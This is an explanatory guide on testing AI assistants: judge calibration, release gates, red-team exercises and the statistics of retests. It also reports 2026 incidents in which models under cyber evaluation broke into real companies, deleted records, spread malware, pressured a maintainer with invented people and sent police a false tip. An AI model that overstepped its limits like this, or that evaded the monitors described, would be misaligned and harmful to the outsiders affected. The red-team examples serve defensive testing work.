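An LLM judge misses some failures and flags some good answers. Calibration measures both kinds of error by comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's. When Fin's staff calibrated their judges, they found that the ones checking whether the agent followed instructions were too harsh. Without calibration, Fin would have kept blocking good changes.

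Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, and the true failure rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are failures, and the judge catches 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 good answers. The total is 925 flags, or 9.25% of answers, which is nearly twice the true failure rate, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. Because good answers far outnumber failures, even a small error rate among them produces many flags.

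*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for working back to the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge catches, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of good answers that it correctly leaves alone, here 0.95. The formula is:

true failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the reported rate as caught failures plus false alarms and solving for the true rate.

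The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of answers that a person has graded. If the pharmacy company's expert grades 100 good answers and the judge wrongly flags five, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. Across that range, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to almost 9%. Grading more answers by hand narrows this range. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

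The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar, and checked it against 164 pairs with known answers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is riskier for a startup, because a new prompt can change how its assistant writes and therefore how often the judge is wrong. Arize recommends recalibrating whenever the judge's model or the kind of task changes, and recording the judge's model, prompt and criteria together so that nobody mistakes a change in the judge for a change in the product.

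Comparing two versions is usually safer than relying on either version's reported rate. With the judge described above, an increase in true failures from 5% to 6% would appear as an increase from 9.25% to 10.1%. Both reported rates would be too high, but the reported increase of 0.85 percentage points would be only slightly smaller than the true one. Fin also advises distrusting individual verdicts and relying on averages and paired comparisons. That advice suits common quality failures. For a harm that the company won't accept even once, a person has to read every flagged answer, and no correction can recover the cases that the judge missed.

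### A release gate for twelve people

The pharmacy company could combine these methods in a gate that takes about an hour of staff time:

| Test before release | What blocks the change |
|---|---|
| Ten conversations about unacceptable harms, such as a child's dose or another customer's order, run 20 times each | A single failure |
| The regression suite, including past incidents, run five times | A case that used to pass and now fails at least twice, until a colleague reads it and approves the release |
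| A backtest on 200 recent conversations, in which the expert reads every answer that the judge flags and 20 others at random | Any new failure that could hurt someone |

Even if all 200 runs in the first row passed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the company would also need the other rows and its weekly transcript reading. Small edits should go through the same tests. A single added line about reply length made the pharmacy assistant stop sending people to a pharmacist, and Tabacof said that Fin tests changes as small as a comma.

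Someone will eventually want to ship a change that has failed its tests. The company should decide in advance who can allow this, and it should not be the person who wrote the change. Whoever allows an exception should write down the reason, and nobody should be able to override the first row. Good user feedback is a poor reason for an exception, since Fin's customers liked being promised refunds, and OpenAI once let favourable user data outweigh its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o.

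## Red-team exercises repeated on a schedule

A release gate tests for failures that a team already knows about. The invented pharmacy company has given its assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses, but nobody has tried to misuse it, so the company has no test for whether a stranger could redirect somebody else's medicine. A red-team exercise is a fixed period in which people follow a written plan to try to cause harms like this one, then report what they find to named owners.

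### What Microsoft learned from testing 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. Microsoft set up the team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, some of them bare models and others complete applications.

For each attack, the team records the system, the actor (the person a tester imitates), the methods, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. The actor need not be hostile, and in some operations testers imitated people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it, but say most safety research assumes a hostile user.

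The team starts with a harm that could happen in the real world and works out how someone might cause it. Mistakes in summarising patient records could do far more damage than mistakes in creative writing, even if the same model does both. The plan also depends on the model's abilities, since there is little point in attacking a small model with coded messages it can't read.

Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which are expensive and usually require full access to the model. One model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. A video-processing application had an outdated software component through which an attacker could have reached internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut off its network access. A startup with no machine-learning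 researchers could look for both kinds of flaw.

As the number of products grew, Microsoft could no longer test everything by hand. It built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of an attack, holds multi-message conversations and scores the replies. Automation lets the team try more attacks and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it works.

The team can't use PyRIT to decide which risks matter or to define a new kind of harm. Language models can detect hate speech in a reply, but they are less reliable at assessing medical advice, so the team asks medical experts. The team also needs people who know how a reply would come across in another language or culture. When it tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three languages, but this may not hold for languages with less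 training data.

All of this is Microsoft's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many flaws the team found, how many the product teams fixed or what the operations cost. The paper is a good guide to running an exercise, but it provides only weak evidence that exercises reduce harm.

### One exercise from start to finish

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides red-teaming into five stages. A team first describes the attacker's abilities and goals, then generates attacks automatically. Next, experts look for what the automated attacks missed. The team then reviews the full transcripts, including tool calls, and finally turns successful attacks into regression tests. Two people at the pharmacy company could do a small version of this in an afternoon.

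They choose one harm and one user. The newest tool is a sensible place to look, so the harm is a diverted parcel and the user is a customer's former partner. One tester should be somebody who didn't build the tool, because its builder is likely to try only the misuses that the tool already prevents. Before they start, they write down the scope:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | Medicine goes to an address that the customer did not choose |
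| User | A former partner who knows the customer's name, date of birth and order number but can't sign in as the customer |
| System | A test copy with this week's prompt, model and tools, and invented customers |
| Allowed | Messages to the assistant, and text in the delivery-notes field |
| Off limits | Real customers, real pharmacies, the model supplier's systems and all other outside systems |
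| Success | The address in the test database changes |
| Time | 60 minutes of attacks, then 30 minutes of review |
| Stopping | Immediately if anything leaves the test copy, or if either tester wants to stop |

The team should block the test copy's access to outside systems instead of trusting everyone to respect the "off limits" row, since tests by AI companies reached real organisations in 2026. The team should check the database to see whether an attack succeeded, rather than rely on the assistant's reply, because the assistant may change an address while sounding reluctant.

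During the hour, the testers should try several classes of attack instead of rewording one. They might make false claims of authority, invent an emergency, place instructions in text that the assistant reads, or build up to the request over a long conversation. They log every attempt with its class, its result and a link to the transcript. If they log only successes, nobody can later tell whether a week with few successes involved 50 attempts or five.

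Suppose the testers make 30 attempts and the address changes in two, both times after a tester claimed to be the customer's carer. Two successes are enough to open an issue, but they don't show how often the attack works, so the testers write 40 varied conversations in which someone claims to be a carer and run them with a short script. The address changes in 12. They also notice that the assistant confirms to a stranger that the customer has an order, which is a smaller leak of private information.

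In the review, the testers rate both findings using the company's existing severity levels. The diverted parcel is Critical, so the engineer who owns the tool switches it off that afternoon and takes on the repair. The other finding goes to a different engineer with a later deadline. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves repairs to the product teams. A company of twelve people can't separate the jobs so completely, but someone other than the engineer who made the repair can retest it.

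Once the repair passes, the team adds the 40 conversations to the regression suite and uses the database check to determine whether each one passes. Another test checks that a real customer who has moved can still change their own address.

### What a clean retest proves

Suppose the engineer's first repair is a new line in the prompt telling the assistant to change addresses only for the account holder. A colleague repeats the 40 conversations, and the address changes in none of them. The attack originally succeeded in 12 of 40 conversations, or 30%. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be 0.7^40, which is less than one in a million, so the repair has almost certainly made this attack harder.

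It may not have stopped it. As with the 100 random transcripts, the highest plausible rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%

At that rate, somebody who tried 20 times would probably succeed. More clean attempts reduce the uncertainty, but slowly:

| Clean attempts | Highest plausible success rate (95% upper bound) | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
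|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

At two minutes each, 300 attempts would take a person ten hours, so this is a good job for a script.

The calculation treats the 40 attempts as independent. If they were four conversations repeated ten times each, and each conversation always ended the same way, the team would have only four independent observations and the upper bound would be 53%. The engineer can also accidentally fit the repair to the test. If the new prompt line mentions carers because all 40 conversations did, a tester who claims to be a neighbour may still succeed. The team can guard against this by showing the engineer only 20 of the conversations, then retesting with the other 20 and some new false claims.

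Repeated retesting can also let an inadequate repair pass by chance. If an attack still succeeds 3% of the time after a repair, there is a 30% chance that 40 attempts will all fail. If an engineer tries three such repairs, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass. The log should therefore include the failed retests, and a repair that passes after several failures should get a longer test.

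A success rate that could be 7% is too high when the attack can redirect a customer's medicine. As with the order-lookup fault, the company should change the tool rather than the prompt. The tool could send a confirmation code to the customer's registered phone and require it before changing the address.

### Automated attacks on agents in use

Most recent work on automated red-teaming is designed for products that keep changing. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that each update to a deployed agent changes how an attack can lead to harm. In its software, one agent proposes a weakness in another, runs experiments and revises the idea. In tests on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, some weaknesses recurred across agents and others appeared only in particular settings. A startup can therefore begin with a published list of attacks, but it also needs some written for its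 own product.

Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues object in *Agent vs. Agent* that existing test sets use fixed prompts and tools, which may not match a company's own system. Their software generates harmful tasks for whatever tools the product has, then uses the results of earlier attacks to refine new ones. *CART* (2026) also uses results from early in a run to decide what to try next. Such systems can imitate a persistent attacker better than a stored list of prompts can. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* adds that most automated methods don't resemble how ordinary people exploit a long conversation. Human testers can reproduce this behavior, but they are slow and often expensive, so GOAT simulates conversations in plain language.

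OpenAI says its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which people were already using. The company responded with a security update that included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". That is a good reason to keep testing and to limit what an agent can do when an attack succeeds.

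*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that after a flaw is found automatically, a person still has to analyse it, then design and release a defence. The paper proposes automating those steps too. At the pharmacy company, somebody would still need to check an automatically written rule, because it might stop fraudulent address changes by refusing every carer who asks about a delivery.

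Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes a simpler way to connect findings to repairs. RAMPART is a free testing framework built on PyRIT. Engineers write each attack as an ordinary software test that runs on every change, and treat a failure like any other bug. When they add a tool to an agent, they can add its safety test in the same code change.

Because a model's output can vary between runs, RAMPART can repeat a test several times and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80 percent of runs". That threshold would be far too lenient for the address tool, since an assistant could meet it while diverting one parcel in five. Requiring every run to pass is better, but an assistant that passes all 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. Tests on every change are therefore best at catching large regressions quickly.

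There is little independent evidence about how well the commercial attack tools work. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which had no company funding, begins to provide some. It includes ten open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios. In each scenario, a separate program checks whether the agent broke its security policy, so the attack tool doesn't grade its own attacks.

They have reported two runs so far, both with a tool called Promptfoo. In one, a coding agent refused throughout ten messages to reveal a secret key. In the other, an office assistant refused to share a confidential memo, then accepted an unverified claim that the project lead had approved the request. After the fifth message, the assistant obtained the figures from a second agent and posted them to the group. This is the same kind of failure as in the pharmacy case with the false carer, and a test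 that ended at the first refusal would have missed it. Two runs are too few to show how often Promptfoo finds an existing flaw.

### ASAPP's automated tests

ASAPP, which sells customer-service agents, uses Promptfoo. According to ASAPP's *Beyond alignment* (2026), the company runs thousands of tests covering more than 50 classes of vulnerability. Some check whether an agent will promise something the business never authorised, and others whether it will reveal one customer's data to another. ASAPP measures the attack success rate for every model update.

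It also turns each newly discovered attack into a template for testing similar attacks. The pharmacy company could do this with the false-carer attack by varying the claimed relationship, the reason for the change and when the claim appears in the conversation.

ASAPP publishes no success rates and names nobody outside the company who has checked its results. A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts, though ASAPP calls it a "deterministic" view of its security. Averaging over many classes can also hide a serious change in one of them, so a startup should look at each class separately. If a company makes 40 attempts in each of 50 classes, and one class goes from no successes to 12, the overall rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

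ASAPP says that having models grade the results removes human bias, but it doesn't report how often the graders are wrong. Fin's judges needed correcting before their verdicts were usable. In a press release, ASAPP also claims that its system "automatically identifies and fixes weaknesses in real time". In its longer description, ASAPP explains how it finds weaknesses but not how it could fix them automatically.

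### Hippocratic AI's clinicians

Hippocratic AI relies much more on people. Its voice agents phone patients about matters like follow-up care and appointments, and do not diagnose or prescribe. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls with the agent, or about 49 each. Nurses at the company reviewed calls flagged for possible errors, and physicians settled cases where needed. The method draws on red-teaming but is closer to very large-scale expert testing.

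| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Severe-harm concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | About 80.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

Bhimani gives three rates for each kind of harm without naming the versions, so matching them to the three Polaris releases in order, as the table does, is an assumption. If that order is right, the severe-harm rate rose between the first two releases while accuracy improved, and a team that watched only accuracy would have missed the rise. If each of the four versions also received a quarter of the calls, severe cases rose from about 46 to 77, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce.

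Bhimani says severe-harm concerns were "eliminated" in the third release. Even if none occurred in a quarter of the calls, the true rate could be as high as about 39 per million calls. The review also depended on somebody flagging the error. Having a second clinician grade a sample of unflagged calls would show how many errors the first clinician misses.

Hippocratic AI has continued testing. Its *Built For Trust* reports more than 725,000 test calls, in which clinicians marked each response as correct, wrong but harmless, or likely to cause minor, severe or fatal harm. Its *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* puts the total at over 775,000. Neither total shows how many calls tested the current version.

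Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* gives more detail about a test of whether the system recognises emergencies. Three nurses labelled each of 3,400 transcripts, and a senior clinician decided the cases where they disagreed too much. The system scored 99.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.54% to 99.87%. Publishing the interval is good practice, but a single score doesn't show how many errors were missed emergencies and how many were needless transfers.

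The clinicians checked the agent, but the company engaged them, reviewed the flagged calls and published the results. The 2025 paper is a preprint, published before peer review. Telecare Aware had earlier relayed criticism from Thomas Dinsmore, who wrote that nobody outside the company had benchmarked its accuracy claims and that the testing apparently did not involve real patients. The later publications clarify some questions about the method, but they also come from the company.

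A startup can't recruit 6,000 clinicians, but the pharmacy company could pay one pharmacist to spend an afternoon imitating patients and rating the answers on the same five-level scale. A second pharmacist could check the flagged answers and a few of the others.

### How often to run each kind of test

Automated attacks, staff exercises and outside experts find different failures, so a startup needs all of them at different intervals.

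| When | Who or what attacks | What it is good for | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Stored attacks and automatic variations | Catching the return of a known failure | New kinds of harm, and errors that only an expert would recognise |
| Weekly | Two members of staff working on one harm | Exploring the newest feature | Misuse that neither of them imagines |
| Quarterly, or before a major launch | Outside experts, such as a pharmacist, a security tester or a native speaker of a customer's language | Finding what the staff don't know enough to notice | Anything that changes after they leave |

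Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft and ASAPP all recommend repeated testing, but none of them compares one interval with another. Weekly and quarterly are therefore matters of judgement. A simple calculation can still help a team choose. Suppose a flaw appears at a random time, the team tests every *T* days, and each test has an independent chance *d* of finding it. On average, the first test comes *T*/2 days after the flaw appears, and the team needs 1/*d* tests to find it, so the flaw lasts:

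*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) days

If staff run a weekly exercise that has a 30% chance of finding a flaw each time, customers are exposed to the flaw for about 20 days on average. A quarterly review by a pharmacist with a 95% chance of finding it leaves them exposed for about 50 days, so the weekly exercise is better for this flaw. But if the flaw is a drug interaction that staff would notice only 5% of the time, the weekly exercise takes about four and a half months on average to find it, and the pharmacist's quarterly review is much faster.

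These percentages are invented, and a startup won't know its own. It could estimate them roughly by having a colleague plant five faults in the test copy and counting how many the testers find.

ASAPP says continuous automated testing lets it release software without waiting for a quarterly security review. That makes sense for known attacks, but automated graders can't replace the pharmacist, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable on medical content. A new tool or a change of model should also trigger an exercise immediately. The weekly slot is still useful because it gives somebody a reason to ask what has changed.

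### Red-teaming as theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed red-teaming in the AI industry and the research literature. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that do little to protect anyone. A startup could easily fall into this by running an exercise every week and telling customers that it tests continuously, without acting on any of the findings.

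A company can ignore 50 reports a year as easily as one, so running exercises more often doesn't answer the objection. The exercises need consequences that the company has agreed to in advance. The pharmacy company switches off the feature after a Critical finding, and the next exercise can't begin until the team has read out the overdue findings from earlier ones. To check whether the exercises have any effect, a customer can ask what the company changed after the last three and how many findings it has fixed and retested.

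But in a company of twelve, the founder who agreed to the rule can suspend it the night before a launch. Writing down the exception and showing it to customers or investors would make that harder, but few startups will volunteer to do so. The founder can also avoid awkward findings by choosing harmless topics. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises, which a team could use to explain why it chose one harm and left out another.

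### Protecting the testers

Red-teaming can also hurt the people who do it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material. They recommend procedures that let testers stop when they need to, and resources to support their mental health. They don't measure how testers are affected or compare ways of protecting them.

A weekly schedule could make this worse if the same people always do the work. Two testers a week means 104 turns a year, which is about nine each for twelve people but about 35 each for three. The team should rotate the topics as well as the people. Trying to divert a parcel is unlikely to upset anyone, but imitating a suicidal customer for an hour might, so nobody should have to do exercises like that two weeks running.

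Skipping distressing topics would protect staff but put customers at risk, because people in crisis may use the assistant whether or not anyone has tested it. A program can reduce the staff's exposure by running the conversations and sorting the replies, so that a person reads 20 replies instead of 200. Someone still has to read those 20 to check the program's judgements.

For these exercises, the company should ask for volunteers and let anyone withdraw without giving a reason. Not having to give a reason is especially important in a small company, where the person asking for volunteers may also decide their pay. Testers should work in pairs for less than the usual hour and have paid time afterwards to talk or take a break. Before the first session, the company should arrange access to counselling. Some material, such as sexual content involving children, is best left to specialist organisations,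 both for legal reasons and to protect the testers.

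## The 2026 tests that reached real companies

The pharmacy company's testers attacked a test copy that could not reach outside systems. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed security tests in which that separation failed and their models reached the internet. Irregular, an outside evaluator, oversaw all these tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular is a startup with about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*.

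Anthropic has published the most detail. Its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it adds to its released products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents below, and Anthropic added the fourth in September.

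| Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It took login details from a real company, downloaded user data and deleted records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then got into a security company's database. |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. |
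| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

### The misconfiguration

Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. The connection was more dangerous because none of the prompts listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack. In at least two of the exercises, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. One fictional company also shared its name with a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the site was not widely known and the initial check missed it.

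Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing that involved thousands of simulations. At a Bloomberg event in November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said his company solved the problem within a day. If the fault was that easy to fix, checking for it before each run would probably have taken little effort too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic says the attack failed.

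A startup is more likely to have this problem with an ordinary test of a web agent. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model, which nobody had asked to attack anything, found a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. The tip was marked as spam, so the police did not waste time on it. Anthropic has since dropped some tests that used public websites and moved others offline.

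### Who noticed, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days later, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

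The search covered 141,006 runs but missed others that also had internet access. Anthropic found those in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They included the break-in by the early Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

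Greg Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked, for the second time, whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026).

Reading a random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed the first three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Irregular says automatic monitoring is also difficult, because a model doing a hacking exercise behaves suspiciously even when it is following the rules. That makes the model's conduct hard to judge, but in an environment that should have no internet access, any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is doing, and a simple alarm can detect it.

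Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which had repeatedly described their targets as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. When staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, carried on in most replays.

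Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. A startup therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to detect that it has left the test. The startup's alarms should respond to what the agent connects to, whatever explanation it gives.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but its findings do not seem to be public yet. METR also published a report on Anthropic's research in November, which is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

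### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of internet access. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the position on 31 August:

| Work | State on 31 August | Conditions for restarting |
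|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Running again after a brief pause | A monitor blocks attempts to leave the test, ends the task and alerts a person. High-risk tests run in stronger isolation. |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Running again | Partners follow a new set of practices for isolation, scope and monitoring. |
| Higher-risk training environments | Mostly running again after several weeks | A similar monitor is in place. Some environments still need a manual review or an improved monitor. |

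Under the new practices, evaluators keep the internet off by default and check that it is off before every evaluation. They also write limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, but a claim would then be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

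In April, before anyone had found the incidents, Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies. A startup can't spare 150 engineers, but it can stop one kind of test for a day and write down the conditions for resuming it.

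### Rules of engagement

Penetration testers also have to avoid attacking the wrong company. Before a test, they and the client agree on a document called the rules of engagement, which usually lists the systems they may attack, the methods they may use, the dates and hours of the test, how to handle any data they find, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The client must own the systems or have the owner's permission, because breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in many countries.

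Anthropic's prompts didn't list permitted targets. A penetration tester who found that the client's name led to somebody else's website would be expected to stop and ask. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A written scope therefore helps, but it may not be enough. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack on the software project even when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A human tester who ignores the rules could lose their job or go to prison, but a model faces neither risk, so each written rule for an agent needs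 a technical control that works even if the agent ignores the rule.

### Checks before each run

Suppose the invented pharmacy company builds an agent that reorders stock by emailing wholesalers and filling in forms on their websites. A careless test could buy real medicine. Before each run, an engineer could complete these checks:

| Check | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| Written scope | Lists three mock wholesalers in the prompt and tells the agent to contact nobody else. Their web addresses end in ".test", an ending that nobody can register on the public internet. |
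| Dummy accounts and data | Uses invented pharmacies and email accounts that deliver only to the team. Removes real passwords and customer records from the test machine. |
| Network isolation | Runs a script on the agent's machine that tries to open several public websites. The run starts only if every attempt fails. |
| A task that the agent can finish or abandon | Completes one order by hand, then checks that the agent can end the run itself. |
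| Time and spending limits | Sets an automatic stop at two hours and a $50 cap on model use, with no payment card available. |
| A person who can stop the run | Names a colleague who will watch throughout and has practised shutting down the machine. |
| Contacts | Lists the model supplier, the hosting company, the real wholesalers and a lawyer, with the name of whoever will call them. |

The engineer should also run the isolation script on an ordinary laptop, where it should succeed. A broken script would fail everywhere and make an open connection look closed. The check is worth repeating before every run because somebody may have changed the network settings since the last one. The script only detects a connection that someone has left open, and doesn't test whether an agent could break out of a closed environment. For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic asks its partners to investigate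 that separately, under close human supervision.

The Anthropic runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Irregular says the trouble usually began late, often after hundreds of steps. A two-hour limit would probably have ended some of them before they reached anyone, and one person can realistically watch a whole run of that length. The spending cap also limits the damage if somebody steals the model access key. Thieves used a key stolen from METR in March to consume a substantial amount of credit.

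A startup can't list contacts for victims it didn't expect, but it can save time by deciding in advance who will trace the owner of an affected system and what the first message will contain, such as the time of the access, what the agent took or changed, and a phone number. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations after identifying its first three incidents.

Some agents need real websites to do their job. Irregular and AISI both argue that controlled internet access can make security tests more realistic. The pharmacy company could first test its agent on saved copies of the wholesalers' pages. If it then needs the live sites, it should ask the wholesalers for permission, allow connections only to those sites and block the final "place order" request.

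### When an outside evaluator runs the test

Irregular ran the test environment, while Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards and a prompt that wrongly said the model had no internet access. Each company could have prevented the incidents by checking the other's assumptions. Anthropic says it is handling the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

There is a good case for holding the evaluator responsible for the test environment. A client often hires an evaluator because it lacks the expertise to build the environment itself. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, who thought that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling its services. But the client decides whether to hand over its agent, and it can ask to see the result of the isolation check first.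 The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to either company's arrangements. Their legal position remains unclear, and none of the companies has said publicly whether regulators were told.

A startup that hires an evaluator should therefore say in the contract who does what. The evaluator could verify the isolation and watch the network, and a named employee of the startup could approve the start of each run. Both should be able to stop a run. The contract should also set a deadline for telling affected outsiders and say who will tell them, so that neither company waits for the other.

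It should require the evaluator to warn all its clients when it finds a fault in one client's test. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Antena 3. But The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google's incident became public later.

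The companies also disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says the public disclosures are not materially separate incidents, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He also criticised Irregular's review for not giving dates for the repairs or naming who was responsible for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have still said they will continue to work with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. A smaller client in the same position could require those dates and names before its next test.

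## Replit's deleted database: how to run a blameless post-mortem

Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure for the tests that reached real companies. He may be right, but "human error" isn't something a team can fix. In a blameless post-mortem, reviewers also ask why the mistake was easy to make and why nothing stopped it from doing harm.

### Where the practice comes from

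John Allspaw described blameless post-mortems in 2012 on the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and reposted the article on his own site, Kitchen Soap (2013). In a comment on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, he says he coined the term "blameless postmortem".

*Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway* quotes Allspaw's argument that when a company punishes, shames or retrains an engineer who contributed to a failure, engineers trust managers less and stop describing exactly what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work really happens, so faults stay hidden and further errors become more likely, which starts the cycle again.

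Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on reliability engineering, applies the same reasoning. Its main rule, quoted in Bring the Donuts' *Blameless Post Mortems*, is to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Otherwise, Google warns, "people will not bring issues to light for fear of punishment."

Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* traces the idea further back, to Sidney Dekker's books on human error and safety, including *Just Culture*, which shares its name with the wider approach. *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* describes a just culture as an effort to balance safety with accountability by studying people's circumstances and how they made their decisions.

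The claim that fear makes people withhold details is plausible, but the evidence that blameless reviews prevent failures is weaker. In a later chapter with the same title, Google says its experience shows that these reviews make systems more reliable, but that experience is not a controlled comparison.

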